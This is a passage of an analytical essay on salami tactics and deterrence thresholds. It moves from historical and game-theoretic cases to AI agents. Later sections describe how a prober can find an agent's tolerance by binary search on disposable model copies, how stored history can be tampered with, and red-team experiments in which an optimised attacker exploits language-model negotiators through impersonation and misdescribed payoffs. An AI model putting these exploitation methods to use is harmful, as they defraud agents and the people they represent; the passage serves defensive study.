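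The "plate-glass window" is a related image from the same period. An intruder can't go through a window gradually, and everyone hears it break, so the defender can't quietly overlook the violation as it could with the private signals in Wolitzky's model.

A defender can also try to use law to remove its own choice about whether to respond. Schelling cites a Norwegian directive of 1949 that required officers to mobilise after an armed attack whether or not the government ordered it, and to assume any order to stop was false. The Swiss army gave its soldiers similar instructions in 1940. Such rules make surrender after an invasion less likely, but they apply only to an armed attack, so a prober who moves a fence doesn't trigger them.

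The same limitation applies to troops. A tripwire force protects the ground it stands on, and a prober can work around it. The Berlin garrison didn't prevent the wall, and the marines on the *Sierra Madre* haven't stopped Chinese ships from ramming their supply boats. A tripwire also fails when the troops are away. Altman warns that China could take islets in the Spratlys without firing a shot while their garrisons shelter elsewhere from severe weather.

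Altman still thinks tripwires are the best tool in many cases, and he considers the lack of one on the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, a serious weakness. But sending troops there could provoke China, and he thinks the opportunity to send them is gradually closing as China grows stronger. In other disputes, he says, allied troops may not deter enough and American troops may not be worth the risk.

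Recent land grabs have tended to target places without a garrison, as Colas also notes. This fits the argument for tripwires but doesn't prove it, because states tend to station troops in places they value and would fight for anyway.

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass prefers forces that can hold their ground for a while. He cites the battalions that NATO decided in 2016 to send to Poland and the Baltic states, and argues that such forces deter better if they strengthen local defence as well as show resolve. If defenders can stop a small seizure while it is happening, the prober must give up or attempt something much larger. Colas, drawing on Altman's research, adds that a vigorous military response during a land grab is often enough to defeat it. Maass recognises that this kind of defence is expensive. Probers choose places of minor importance, and a defender may not want to fortify all of them.

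### Small penalties and random ones

A mild response avoids the choice between war and acquiescence. Schelling mentions that crowds could surround American tanks during riots because soldiers were unlikely to fire machine guns just to keep people off the armour. The solution was a bumper that automatically gave a mild electric shock to anyone who touched it, so nobody had to decide whether one more hand on the tank justified shooting.

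Governments can respond to small steps with penalties that take effect slowly. In June 1945, French troops occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy and announced that they would treat any attempt to remove them as a hostile act. President Truman told General de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left, and it did. The French could not treat the loss of supplies as an attack, but Truman was lucky that they depended completely on the United States.

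*Salami Tactics* recommends preparing a variety of such penalties in advance, including economic sanctions, cyber operations and a fait accompli of one's own elsewhere. In Altman's example, if China seized the largest of the Senkaku Islands, Japan could occupy the smaller ones that were still empty. China would then have to decide whether to start a fight over them.

A small penalty may fail to deter because the prober can accept it and still gain. If a slice is worth 5 to the prober and the penalty is 4, the prober will carry on. If the defender notices only half the slices, even a penalty of 9 is too small, because it averages 4.5 per slice. The American mission in Berlin made this point in 1961 when it asked for countermeasures that would overshoot the mark. A penalty can outweigh the gain from a violation and still be far smaller than a war.

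A defender that lacks the resources to answer every slice could answer some at random, as Schelling suggested with his occasional booby trap. If it responds to one slice in ten and each response uses up 20 units, it uses an average of only 2 units per slice. For a slice of fixed size, the harm needed to deter the prober is the prober's gain divided by the chance of punishment, so a response must inflict more than 50 to outweigh a gain of 5. Taking many small slices then becomes a disadvantage, because each one carries another chance of a response. The chance of taking twenty without a response is about 12 per cent.

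Random responses are hard to commit to. When the draw calls for a response, the defender must again lose 20 over something worth 5, and it will be tempted to draw again. To prevent this, the defender needs a rule that somebody else carries out, or a lottery that outsiders can check. Nine slices in a row will also go unanswered 39 per cent of the time, and the prober may then conclude that the defender never responds. And if the chosen incident turns out to be an accident, the defender has inflicted a very large penalty on an innocent party.

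### Judging the running total

A defender can keep a record of incidents and respond to the total instead of judging each one separately. The economist Ariel Rubinstein proposed such a rule in 1979 for offences that may be accidents. The authority punishes only when the number of offences exceeds the number expected from accidents by more than a margin, which grows with the length of the record but more slowly than the record itself. An innocent person is therefore very unlikely to exceed the margin, while anyone who offends deliberately at a steady rate eventually will. If both sides care about the distant future as much as the present, the rule deters deliberate offences.

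Roy Radner adapted the idea in 1985 to an employer and a worker who do discount the future. The employer can see what the worker produces but can't tell laziness from bad luck. It reviews the total at the end of a fixed period, allows for some bad luck, and withdraws cooperation for a while if the total still falls short. Then a new review period begins with a clean record. The more patient the two sides are, the closer they can get to full cooperation.

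The mathematics rests on the fact that random errors partly cancel out while deliberate slices add up. Suppose the defender measures what the prober takes in each round, with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. After $T$ rounds, slices of size $d$ add up to $dT$, but the standard deviation of the total error is only $\sqrt{T}$. The expected total reaches three standard deviations when

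$$dT = 3\sqrt{T}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad T = \left(\frac{3}{d}\right)^2.$$

By then the prober has taken $dT = 9/d$.

| Size of each slice | Rounds until the total stands out | Amount taken by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 900 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 90,000 | 900 |

Halving the slice lets the prober take twice as much before the total stands out, but doing so takes four times as long. Tracking the running total therefore limits the speed of a campaign much better than its eventual size. This test is also less reliable than it looks in the table. At the point shown, the measured total has only an even chance of being above the line. An innocent party has about a 1 in 740 chance of being above it at any single review, but the overall chance of a false alarm is much higher if the defender checks after every round.

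Long review periods also work only if the prober is patient. At $\delta = 0.99$, a punishment 900 rounds away has about 0.01 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, so it deters nobody. At $\delta = 0.999$, it has about 40 per cent. A defender could review more often, but that allows faster skimming. With a margin of three standard deviations, a prober who knows the rule can take about 0.3 per round if reviews come every 100 rounds and about 0.1 if they come every 900.

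The defender can do much better when the gains accumulate where it can measure them directly. A surveyor can compare the position of a border fence with a map from ten years ago instead of adding up 900 doubtful reports. If that single measurement has the same standard deviation of 1, a shift of 3 units stands out whatever the size of the steps. A prober moving 0.1 at a time reaches that point after 30 rounds, having taken 3 units rather than 90. Gains in fish or payments can't be measured this way, so the defender has to rely on the sum of noisy reports.

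Even after a defender detects a campaign, a response is worthwhile only if it undoes more than the latest slice. In the earlier example of slices worth 5 and responses that used up 20, a response that recovered everything taken so far would become worthwhile at the fifth slice, when the total reached 25. A prober therefore has good reason to make each gain irreversible before taking the next, for instance by building a runway on it.

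### When an alliance has to vote

An alliance has to agree on what happened before it can respond. Aambø (2026), in *Collective deterrence as a classification problem*, treats its voting rule like a medical test, which can miss a disease or find one that isn't there. Each member votes to retaliate with probability $p$ after a real attack and with probability $q$ after a false alarm, such as an accident or an attack by someone else. The alliance retaliates if it gets enough votes. With $n$ equal members and $k$ votes required, the chance of retaliating after a real attack is

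$$R = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} p^j (1-p)^{n-j},$$

and the chance of a mistaken retaliation, $F$, is the same expression with $q$ in place of $p$.

The table gives the formula's results for an alliance of four under two of Aambø's settings. In the first, members are resolute and well informed ($p = 0.85$, $q = 0.05$). In the second, they are hesitant and less sure what happened ($p = 0.6$, $q = 0.2$).

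| Votes needed | Resolute: real attack | Resolute: false alarm | Hesitant: real attack | Hesitant: false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99.9% | 19% | 97% | 59% |
| 2 | 99% | 1.4% | 82% | 18% |
| 3 | 89% | 0.05% | 48% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 52% | under 0.01% | 13% | 0.2% |

A small or deniable violation makes the members hesitant to retaliate. If all four must agree, the chance of retaliation falls from 52 per cent to 13, whereas if two votes are enough, it falls from 99 per cent to 82. A prober who keeps its violations ambiguous therefore benefits most from a unanimity rule.

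Aambø compares seven ways of weighting the votes across fourteen settings, and scores each rule by $R - F$. Giving the four members equal votes and requiring two to retaliate does best overall, though one other weighting matches it on average. The paper calls this majority rule, although two votes is only half. Letting one member decide alone does worst. Excluding one setting in which the members are almost guessing, the two-vote rule leads to retaliation after 92 per cent of attacks and 12 per cent of false alarms. At those rates, an attacker would go ahead only if its gain from an unpunished attack was more than about 11.5 times its loss from retaliation. If it also counts the 12 per cent chance of being punished even if it doesn't attack, as attackers do in Baliga and colleagues' model, the figure falls to 10.

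Aambø presents these results as illustrations, and two of the assumptions favour the voting rule. One is that members err independently, but real allies share intelligence and may all rely on the same mistaken report. The other is that the score treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, however often each occurs. If only one incident in twenty were a real attack, about 71 per cent of the retaliations under the best rule would be mistakes, which an alliance with nuclear weapons could not accept.

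An alliance could use different rules to authorise different responses. NATO has moved in this direction by letting its supreme commander authorise fire on a drone, where a mistake would do little harm, while still taking major decisions by consensus.

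## Why might a trained AI agent's threshold be easy to exploit?

A trained AI agent often has no explicit rule for when to retaliate, unlike an alliance, which can write down who may fire and at what. Its developers adjust the numerical weights of a neural network until the agent performs well in training, and its tolerance for bad behaviour emerges as a by-product. The point at which the agent actually starts to retaliate is its *implicit threshold*. Nobody chose this threshold or knows where it lies until someone tries violations of many sizes.

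### How training leaves the threshold open

In the repeated game, the prober can choose a violation of any size from 0 to 1. A developer might train an agent for this game only with partners who cooperate fully (0) or defect fully (1). The agent would learn to cooperate with the cooperators and punish the defectors, but its training would contain no evidence about how to treat a partner whose violation is 0.1. Any rule that prescribes no retaliation at 0 and certain retaliation at 1 would fit the training equally well.

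The table compares three such responses. As before, punishment is permanent and $\delta = 0.9$.

| Agent retaliates | Chance of retaliation at 0.1 | Prober's best violation | Prober's total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.05 | 100% | 0.05 | 31 | 28.5 |
| With a probability equal to the violation | 10% | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Above 0.95 | 0% | 0.95 | 49 | 1.5 |

All three agents earn the same scores with their training partners, 30 points with a cooperator and 9 with a defector. But with a prober who knows how they respond, their scores range from 1.5 to 30. An agent's *exploitability* is how much an opponent that adapts to it can gain at its expense, and the training scores here don't reveal it.

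If the training data don't determine the agent's response, something else must, such as the network's design or its random starting weights. This is an inference from how training works. Language models are a less extreme case than the example because their training text contains many partial betrayals, from late rent to padded expenses, but that text still doesn't determine how a particular agent should respond to a particular shortfall.

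Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) ran into a closely related gap in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, when they trained agents on a game called Coins. Two players move around a small board and gain 1 point for each coin they pick up, but a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of its colour. Agents trained to cooperate never took each other's coins, so they had no experience to help them estimate what a stolen coin was worth to the thief. Lerer and Peysakhovich had to add a second stage of training, in which the learner sometimes played selfishly or at random, to get estimates accurate enough to use.

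Tests of early language models show that implicit thresholds can differ widely. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) had three models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against random opponents with different defection rates. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated when the opponent defected in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Llama 3 was uncooperative unless the opponent always cooperated. Llama 2 and Llama 3 are successive models from the same company, so a threshold can change greatly between versions, probably without anyone intending it. The experiment varied only the frequency of defection, so it did not measure tolerance of small violations.

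### Two agents with a designed tolerance

Lerer and Peysakhovich, who worked at Facebook's AI laboratory, wanted an agent whose tolerance was explicit. They based it on tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Copying doesn't work in a game like Coins, where no single move counts as defection, so their *approximate Markov tit-for-tat* (amTFT) measures how much the partner gains by misbehaving.

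The agent first learns two ways of playing, one that maximises both players' combined points and one that maximises its own. It starts a game by playing cooperatively. After each move by its partner, it simulates the rest of the game twice, once from the partner's actual move and once from the move a cooperator would have made. The difference in the partner's points is the gain $D_t$, which the agent adds to a running debit:

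$$W_t = W_{t-1} + D_t.$$

When the debit exceeds a threshold $T$, the agent plays selfishly for long enough to make the partner lose more than it gained. The agent then resets the debit to zero and cooperates again. The theoretical version assumes perfect estimates, so any gain triggers punishment. The working version needs a higher threshold because its estimates contain errors.

Small gains therefore add up in amTFT. A second algorithm lets some of them escape. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, designed it for games in which an agent can't see what its partner does. In one of their games, two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake, and each should leave the young fish to swim across and grow. Neither can watch the other, so *consequentialist conditional cooperation* (CCC) looks only at the agent's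 own average reward. The agent cooperates as long as that average stays above

$$T = (1-\alpha)\rho_{CC} + \alpha\rho_{CD},$$

where $\rho_{CC}$ is what it earns per round when both sides cooperate, $\rho_{CD}$ is what it earns when it cooperates and the partner defects, and $\alpha$ sets its leniency.

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, these rewards are 3 and 0, so an $\alpha$ of 0.1 gives a threshold of 2.7. A partner who commits a violation of 0.09 in every round leaves the agent with 2.73 a round, and the agent never retaliates. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that defection doesn't pay for a partner who pushes the agent's long-run average below the threshold. A direct inference from the theorem is that this guarantee doesn't cover a partner who takes a little every round but keeps the average just above the threshold.

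Averaging also makes an agent with a long record of good rounds slow to notice bad ones. The table shows when each algorithm would retaliate, with a threshold of 1 for amTFT and 2.7 for CCC. These are calculations from the published rules, not experimental results.

| Steady violation | amTFT | CCC, new partner | CCC, after 900 peaceful rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | After 51 rounds | Never | Never |
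| 0.05 | After 11 rounds | Never | Never |
| 0.2 | After 3 rounds | After 1 round | After 900 rounds |
| 1 | After 1 round | After 1 round | After 100 rounds |

CCC tolerates a fixed rate of gains from defection, so a partner can gain more without punishment the longer the game lasts. A partner who has cooperated for 900 rounds can defect outright for the next hundred before CCC responds. amTFT limits the partner's total unpunished gains to 1, no matter how small each gain is or how long the partner has cooperated.

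The experiments mostly tested outright defection. In Coins, a partner earned 65 points on average by cooperating with an amTFT agent and 32 by defecting. With an agent that always cooperated, it earned 68 by cooperating and 109 by defecting. Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a selfish learner against a fixed amTFT agent to see whether it could find a way to cheat, and it learned to cooperate. This is better evidence than the scores that salami tactics fail against amTFT, because the learner could try small thefts as well as large ones.

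CCC did well when harm arrived steadily but failed when it arrived in rare, large amounts. In a modified version of the video game Pong, a player who scored gained 1 point and the opponent lost 2. CCC's partner earned 3.3 points more by cooperating than by defecting. Peysakhovich and Lerer then changed the penalty to a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points. The average harm was the same, but in games of 1,000 time steps it often came too late for CCC to respond, and the partner now earned 5.7 points more by defecting. Against amTFT, which estimates gains from the move itself, the partner still earned 2.5 points more by cooperating.

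The amTFT rule is also exploitable because it counts what the partner gains rather than what the agent loses. A stolen coin adds about 1 to the debit although the agent loses 2, and sabotage that doesn't benefit the partner adds nothing. If the agent also consistently underestimates the gain from some kind of move by 0.1, a partner can keep gaining 0.1 at a time that way indefinitely. Lerer and Peysakhovich warn that any such bias builds up over time, and estimates are most likely to be biased for moves that were rare in training.

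### Price cuts of every size

In a 2020 study, the economist Emilio Calvano and three co-authors directly varied the size of the violation. They simulated markets in which pricing algorithms learned by trial and error to set one of 15 prices, remembering only the previous period's prices. Nobody told the algorithms to collude, but in the main experiment two of them usually settled on prices well above the competitive level. The economists then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period and let the other respond as it had learned to.

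The other algorithm cut its own price in the next period, and in most cases both had returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable more than 95 per cent of the time. Its size made little difference. When both firms had been charging 1.78, the rival responded with a cut of about 13 per cent whether the forced price was 1.74 or 1.43. A reduction of 2 per cent therefore drew the same punishment as one of 20 per cent. (In a summary of an earlier version on the Oxford Law Blogs, the economists called the punishments proportional to the deviation, but the published figures show only a slight and irregular relation.)

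These agents had hardly any tolerance to exploit, which their training may explain. Each algorithm tried prices at random for much of its training, so by chance alone it had tried every price in every situation about 20 times and had as much experience with small price cuts as with large ones. Its short memory also did little harm, because it had learned to cut its price after any departure from one particular pair of prices, so a prober couldn't shift the baseline gradually. Both explanations are inferences. The test was also limited because, with 15 prices, no cut could be smaller than about 2 per cent, and the economists forced brief cuts rather than a slow decline.

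### One forced betrayal of a language model

Language-model agents have learned from text rather than from millions of rounds of one game. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports a test on them much like Calvano's. Two agents based on Google's Gemini Pro each chose how much to produce, and higher total output lowered the price for both. Two selfish producers would each make 5 units. The agents gradually cut their output to 3.75 units each, which maximised their combined profit.

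In the sixth round, the researchers forced one agent to raise its output to 5.625, and the other retaliated by producing 5. They then forced the first agent down to 2.5, as a kind of apology, and the other returned to 3.75.

The agent retaliated and then forgave, but this tested its response to full defection rather than to a small slice. Producing 5.625 units is the most profitable reply to 3.75, and it raises the offender's profit for the round from 28.1 to 31.6. Producing 3.9 units would have gained the offender about 0.5 at a similar loss to the other side, but Yao and colleagues report no result for an excess that small. The retaliation may also have come partly from instructions. In another game in the same paper, the prompt told agents to punish a partner who exploited them, without defining exploitation.

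Yao and colleagues fitted formulas to the agents' choices and written reasoning. In these formulas, the weight an agent puts on joint profit depends on the partner's latest excess but not on earlier ones. The punishment term carries over from round to round but fades. If half of it fades each round, a constant excess of 0.1 raises the term toward 0.2 but never above it. If the formulas held for small violations, steady skimming would provoke at most a mild response. This remains a hypothesis because the formulas are based mainly on one large violation.

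A prober could also exploit the baseline an agent uses to judge its profit, as one reasoning trace in the paper illustrates. Two agents were bidding for shares of a resource, and both would earn more if both bid low. One had cut its bid to 0.1, but its partner had cut only to 0.2. The first agent calculated that its profit was 0.566, compared with 0.50 before either had cut and 0.90 if both bid 0.1. It decided not to retaliate, partly because it was still better off than at the start. That was sensible after a single round, but an agent that keeps comparing its profit with the uncooperative starting point will accept any division that leaves it slightly above 0.50, so its partner can keep most of the benefit of cooperating.

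### Copies, rehearsal and memory

A human defender may also have an untested threshold, but a prober may be able to test an AI agent's threshold on copies first. Copies of a model with the same weights and instructions have essentially the same threshold, and running many of them is cheap. If the developer has published the weights, the prober can run copies on its own computers, where the developer can't see them.

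Suppose an agent's threshold lies at one of 100 levels. The prober tries a violation at level 50 on a disposable copy. If the copy retaliates, the threshold is at level 50 or below, and if it doesn't, the threshold is higher. Each further probe uses a new copy to test the middle of the remaining range. The number of possible levels falls from 100 to at most 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and then 1, so seven probes are always enough to find the threshold.

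In Tirole's model, rehearsal raises the prober's average gain from 1/4 to 1/2 per round, because the prober can then take exactly as much as the defender will tolerate. Rehearsal also removes the risk of a rupture, so the actual target never retaliates and its operator has no incident to investigate. Khrushchev could only practise on NATO itself, and every probe put it on guard.

The arithmetic holds only if a threshold found in rehearsal also applies in the real encounter. Instructions and history can shift the threshold, and the effect of history may be large. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven openly available models play four cooperation games, with copies of the same model playing each other for up to 500 rounds. They varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model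 and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 per cent of the time when it could see two rounds and 20.6 per cent when it could see 80. A prober would therefore have to reproduce the agent's memory settings as well as its weights.

Many models cooperated most when they could see only a few rounds, typically no more than five. An operator who wants smooth cooperation therefore has a reason to keep the history short, but a short history makes salami tactics easier. Suppose an agent retaliates when its partner's position has moved by more than 0.2 since the oldest round it can see. If it can see two rounds back, a prober can advance by 0.1 a round and reach full defection in ten rounds. If it can see 80 rounds back, the prober can still reach full defection without triggering retaliation, but it must slow to 0.0025 a round and take 400 rounds. Liu and colleagues measured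 how memory length affects cooperation but did not test gradual violations, so the danger of short memory is an inference.

The content of an agent's history matters as much as its length. When Liu and colleagues replaced the visible history with an invented record of cooperation, without changing the prompt's length, cooperation largely recovered. An opponent who could tamper with an agent's stored history might be able to restore its cooperation in the same way.

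Most deployed models also keep the same weights until their developer releases an update. A model can become wary during a conversation, or through notes from earlier ones, but without notes it starts the next conversation as trusting as before. Unlike Ukraine after Crimea, an agent with fixed weights and no notes would respond to a second seizure in a new conversation as it did to the first.

### What protects an AI agent

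Software has advantages as a defender too, though the case for them is also mostly inference. An agent that handles payments or computing time can often keep a complete and exact log, so it doesn't need many rounds to distinguish a small shortfall from noise. A shortfall of 0.1 a round adds up to exactly 10 after a hundred rounds. A few lines of ordinary code can keep that total outside the model, much as amTFT keeps its debit, and compare it with the original agreement instead of the previous round.

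A program with a coded rule, such as retaliating whenever the debit reaches 1, follows it even when retaliation is no longer worthwhile. Human defenders often hold back in that situation, and an agent that reasons about each move might too. *SODE* (Jung, Oh et al., 2026) found that small reasoning models tended to put too much weight on immediate payoffs and too little on the reciprocity that sustains cooperation. A brief reminder to consider the total across all rounds made several of them more reciprocal, so the wording of a prompt can also move a threshold.

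The developer can test all 100 levels before a prober does, in only 100 short sessions, and then correct every copy with one retraining. But a prober can find the new threshold with seven more probes, so moving it is not enough. Retraining helps if it makes the threshold low or teaches the agent to respond to the total of many small encroachments.

An agent is harder to rehearse against if each copy privately draws its own random threshold. A program, unlike a government, will also keep to the first threshold it draws. If the copies draw from between 0 and 1, a prober who tests seven copies learns almost nothing about the eighth, and the prober's average gain in Tirole's model returns to 1/4 a round. If they draw from between 0 and 0.2, the prober's best demand is 0.1 and its average gain is only 0.05, but the agents will also retaliate against more honest mistakes.

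Adding randomness to each reply protects the agent much less. If a copy gives a misleading reply one time in five, the prober can repeat each probe nine times and take the majority reply. That takes 63 probes instead of seven and locates the threshold about 87 per cent of the time.

A model that serves many users can also use its scale to its advantage. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) is a theoretical analysis of repeated games in which language models advise many clients at once. In its construction, a model occasionally has all its clients in one role make the same test move, at privately randomised times. Another player can hide some deviations among these tests, but only if the total in each block of rounds stays within a tolerance band around the expected number. This method combines a running total with randomness. It still tolerates small violations, but the band can be narrow enough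 to keep their effect on payoffs below any chosen limit.

### Are people harder to exploit?

The best-known experiment on tolerance of gradual wrongdoing is no longer reliable evidence. Gino and Bazerman (2009), in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, asked 76 people to approve or reject estimates of the money in pictured jars, each of which held about $10. For half of them, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to $14. For the others, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14. Over the last six rounds, when both groups saw the same inflated estimates, people approved 52 per cent of them after a gradual rise and 24 per cent after a sudden one.

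In a February 2025 statement on the website Many Co-Authors, Bazerman wrote that he no longer stood by the paper's claims. He said he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and that it had not confirmed the original findings. The related idea that people slide gradually into corruption themselves is also disputed. Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, reports on four experiments that contradict it. The evidence about people is therefore weak. Researchers could test the same sequence of jars on thousands of copies of a language model at little expense, and would learn more about the model than this experiment established about people.

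Measurements of general cooperativeness are more reliable. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1 per cent of rounds when they kept the same partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. Most of the models cooperated more than people in both conditions. Qwen cooperated in every round, which leaves its threshold untested. Jung and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were often slow to retaliate against extortionate partners, whereas people in an earlier experiment had withdrawn cooperation.

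Negotiation experiments seem to show the same softness, but they are easy to misread. *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared people with four small OpenAI models in bargaining over a house. The buyer would pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept $225,000 or more. On a rigidity index from 0 (steady concessions) to 1 (a single short burst of concessions), human buyers scored 0.64 and model buyers 0.008 to 0.39. Model sellers scored 0.56 to 0.74, close to the human sellers' 0.72.

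The buyers with the lowest score, those based on GPT-4.1-mini, typically paid $225,000, the best price a buyer could get, even though the model buyers might look easy to push around. Human buyers typically paid $230,000. Copies of the same model played both sides, and the sellers often gave away their minimum price early. None of these negotiations included an opponent built to press for small, repeated concessions. Such an opponent might have found a weakness in either role.

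## What happens when opponents push language-model agents?

In several experiments published in 2026, researchers set language models against more demanding opponents. Some searched for whatever tactic earned the most, while others took a steady unfair share or openly broke a contract. An agent can withstand one kind of pressure and give way to another, so it matters whether an experiment tested small steps or some other kind of pressure.

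### An opponent trained only on profit

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026), in *Profit is the Red Team*, gave an attacking model the sole aim of earning as much as possible from one particular target. In their main game, the attacker and the target have up to ten turns to agree on how to divide 100 units. A deal costs each player 30 units, so a player's *surplus* is its share minus 30. If they don't agree, both get zero.

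OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played the attacker throughout. An automated search wrote variations on the attacker's instructions, tried each in sample games against the target, kept the four that earned the most, and varied those again. Five rounds produced about 60 sets of instructions. The search received only the average profit as feedback, with no guidance on which tactics to use. Wang and colleagues then tested the best set against the same target in 20 new games and compared the results with 20 games in which the attacker had only basic instructions.

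Any deal creates a combined surplus of 40, because the players share 100 units and have combined costs of 60. If the attacker's surplus is above 40, the target's must be negative, even though the target could have refused and ended with zero. A surplus of 65 means the attacker took 95 units and the target accepted 5, which was 25 less than its costs.

| Target | Attacker's surplus before the search | Attacker's surplus after | Target's surplus after |
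|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65 | −25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

GPT-5.2 also accepted very bad terms when it made a deal, although the attacker averaged slightly less than 40 against it. That average is lower because it includes games that ended without a deal. The two players' averages add up to 26, and each deal is worth 40, so 13 of the 20 games must have ended in a deal. In those 13 games GPT-5.2 lost about 20 units on average, which is more than three of the other five targets lost. It refused more often than they did, since they agreed to a deal every time.

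The other games had similar results. In one, two players could fund a project that cost 100 and was worth 70 to each of them. The attacker got GPT-OSS-120B to pay for the whole project every time, so the attacker gained 70 and the target lost at least 30.

Much of what the attackers wrote resembled hard bargaining. They claimed that time was short, opened with extreme figures, and offered a few choices that all favoured them. Some went further and impersonated officials, threatened penalties for haggling, or misdescribed how the game calculated its payoffs. Wang and colleagues emphasise that the attackers did not rely mainly on *prompt injection*, which is text posing as instructions that the agent must obey. But many of the examples they print do contain such text, so bargaining is harder to distinguish from fraud than this suggests.

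Two of the tactics resemble advancing in small steps. In a negotiation over renting a computer chip, some attackers raised their offers slightly while repeatedly asking for the seller's lowest price, which is a way of probing for the threshold. Others made small concessions and asked for one in return each time. But Wang and colleagues scored only the final deal, so their results don't separate the effect of gradual pressure from that of a single brazen demand. Each game also allowed only one agreement, so a target that lost 25 units lost them all at once rather than in slices.

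The experiment does bear on how a prober might prepare, because the attacker could practise on a target as often as it liked before the games that counted, as in the rehearsal on copies described earlier. About 60 attempts at writing instructions were enough to turn a roughly even split into a heavy loss for most targets.

### Do better instructions help?

Wang and colleagues also tried to protect the targets. They took the games in which a target had ended below zero, had the same model summarise its mistakes as a short list of rules, and put the list at the start of its instructions. Every target then averaged above zero in the division game against the attacker that had exploited it. GPT-5.2 improved from −13.1 to 9.3 and GPT-OSS-120B from −25 to 7. MiniMax-M2.5 had the lowest average afterwards, at 1.55, up from −17.85.

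This is a large gain from an easy measure, but an even split would have given each target 20. The low averages could mean that the targets now refused many offers, or that they accepted deals only slightly above their costs. If the rules amount to "never accept less than your costs", the red line is at a surplus of zero, and an attacker can still try to push a target's surplus from 20 down to zero.

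The rules also came from games against the same attacker the targets later faced, so a new search might find tactics the rules don't cover. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary evidence that the protected targets hold up in most settings against attackers that have run a new search, although a minority need further rounds of attack and repair.

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) had 17 openly available models negotiate on behalf of a simulated person, for example over a refund or a deposit. An agent succeeded only if it reached the right outcome without accepting less than the person's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing confidential information. Success rates ranged from 6 to 75 per cent. Liu tried to improve the rate on one model, but neither different instructions nor a check written in code raised it much.

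The two results are compatible, because Liu set a much harder task. Wang's rules had to block one attacker in one kind of game, and a target passed if it made a profit. Liu's agents had to respect several duties at once under seven tactics.

Liu's experiment also shows how much the other side can gain from knowing a threshold. The opposing negotiator followed a fixed program. If the agent revealed the lowest amount its client would accept, the program offered exactly that amount and would not go higher. A simple rule-based agent normally obtained 70 per cent of the best possible gain, but adding one sentence that revealed the limit reduced its gain to zero.

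The language models revealed the limit in 2 to 80 per cent of negotiations, depending on the model. A prober facing a model that reveals its limit more often can find this threshold by asking, without a series of violations. Asking works less well for an implicit threshold, because the agent can only predict how it would respond to a small violation, and its prediction could be wrong.

### Partners that take a steady share

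Neither of these experiments lets an opponent take a little, wait, and take a little more. Jung and colleagues came closer when they paired five small, openly available models with *extortionate* partners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An extortionate partner cooperates with a probability that depends on both players' moves in the previous round. It sets these probabilities so that it always gains more than the other player, with gains measured from the 1 point a round that each would get if both always defected.

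Suppose the ratio is three to one. A player who cooperates in every round then earns about 1.9 points a round, while the partner earns about 3.7. The player is being exploited but still earns more than under mutual defection.

Each game lasted 30 rounds, and each model played 50 games against each of four partners, two extortionate and two generous. Jung and colleagues subtracted a model's cooperation rate with the extortionate partners from its rate with the generous ones. A score close to 1 means the model almost always cooperated with the generous partners and almost never with the extortionate ones.

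The two models trained mainly to follow instructions, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, averaged −0.03. They cooperated about as much with a partner that cheated them as with one that was generous. Llama was 28 percentage points more likely to cooperate after its partner had betrayed it than after both had cooperated. Three models that reason at length before answering averaged 0.29, ranging from 0.02 for Olmo 3 to 0.53 for Qwen3. The reminder about total scores raised Qwen3 to 0.80 but did not help Llama.

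The compliant models can fairly be called exploitable, but their behaviour wasn't necessarily a mistake in this experiment. Their partners followed fixed rules, and retaliation could never change those rules. Against such an extortionate partner, a player earns the most points by cooperating every time. Retaliation would make sense against a partner that learns, but Jung and colleagues didn't include one.

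The experiment therefore tests steady skimming, which is one form of small-step pressure. It doesn't test salami tactics, because the partner never increased its share. The game has only two moves, so each betrayal was a full defection. As in the earlier experiment with random opponents, violations varied in frequency but not in size.

### Buyers who stop believing the seller

The size of the violation did vary in an experiment in *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026). In August 2026, they entered several programs in an open competition where agents and some people play economic games against each other. In one game, a seller offers 20 items one at a time. The seller knows whether each item is good, but the buyer sees only whether the seller recommends it. An honest seller recommends the good items and no others.

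Galat and Rizoiu randomly assigned each of 7,391 games a *dose* of dishonesty, the share of bad items that the seller would recommend. The dose was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent. They fixed their main tests before looking at the results.

A buyer can rationally put up with some dishonesty. Let $p$ be the share of items that are good, $v$ the value of a good item to the buyer, and $c$ the price. A buyer who follows every recommendation pays for all the good items and for a share $q$ of the bad ones, which are worthless. The buyer breaks even when

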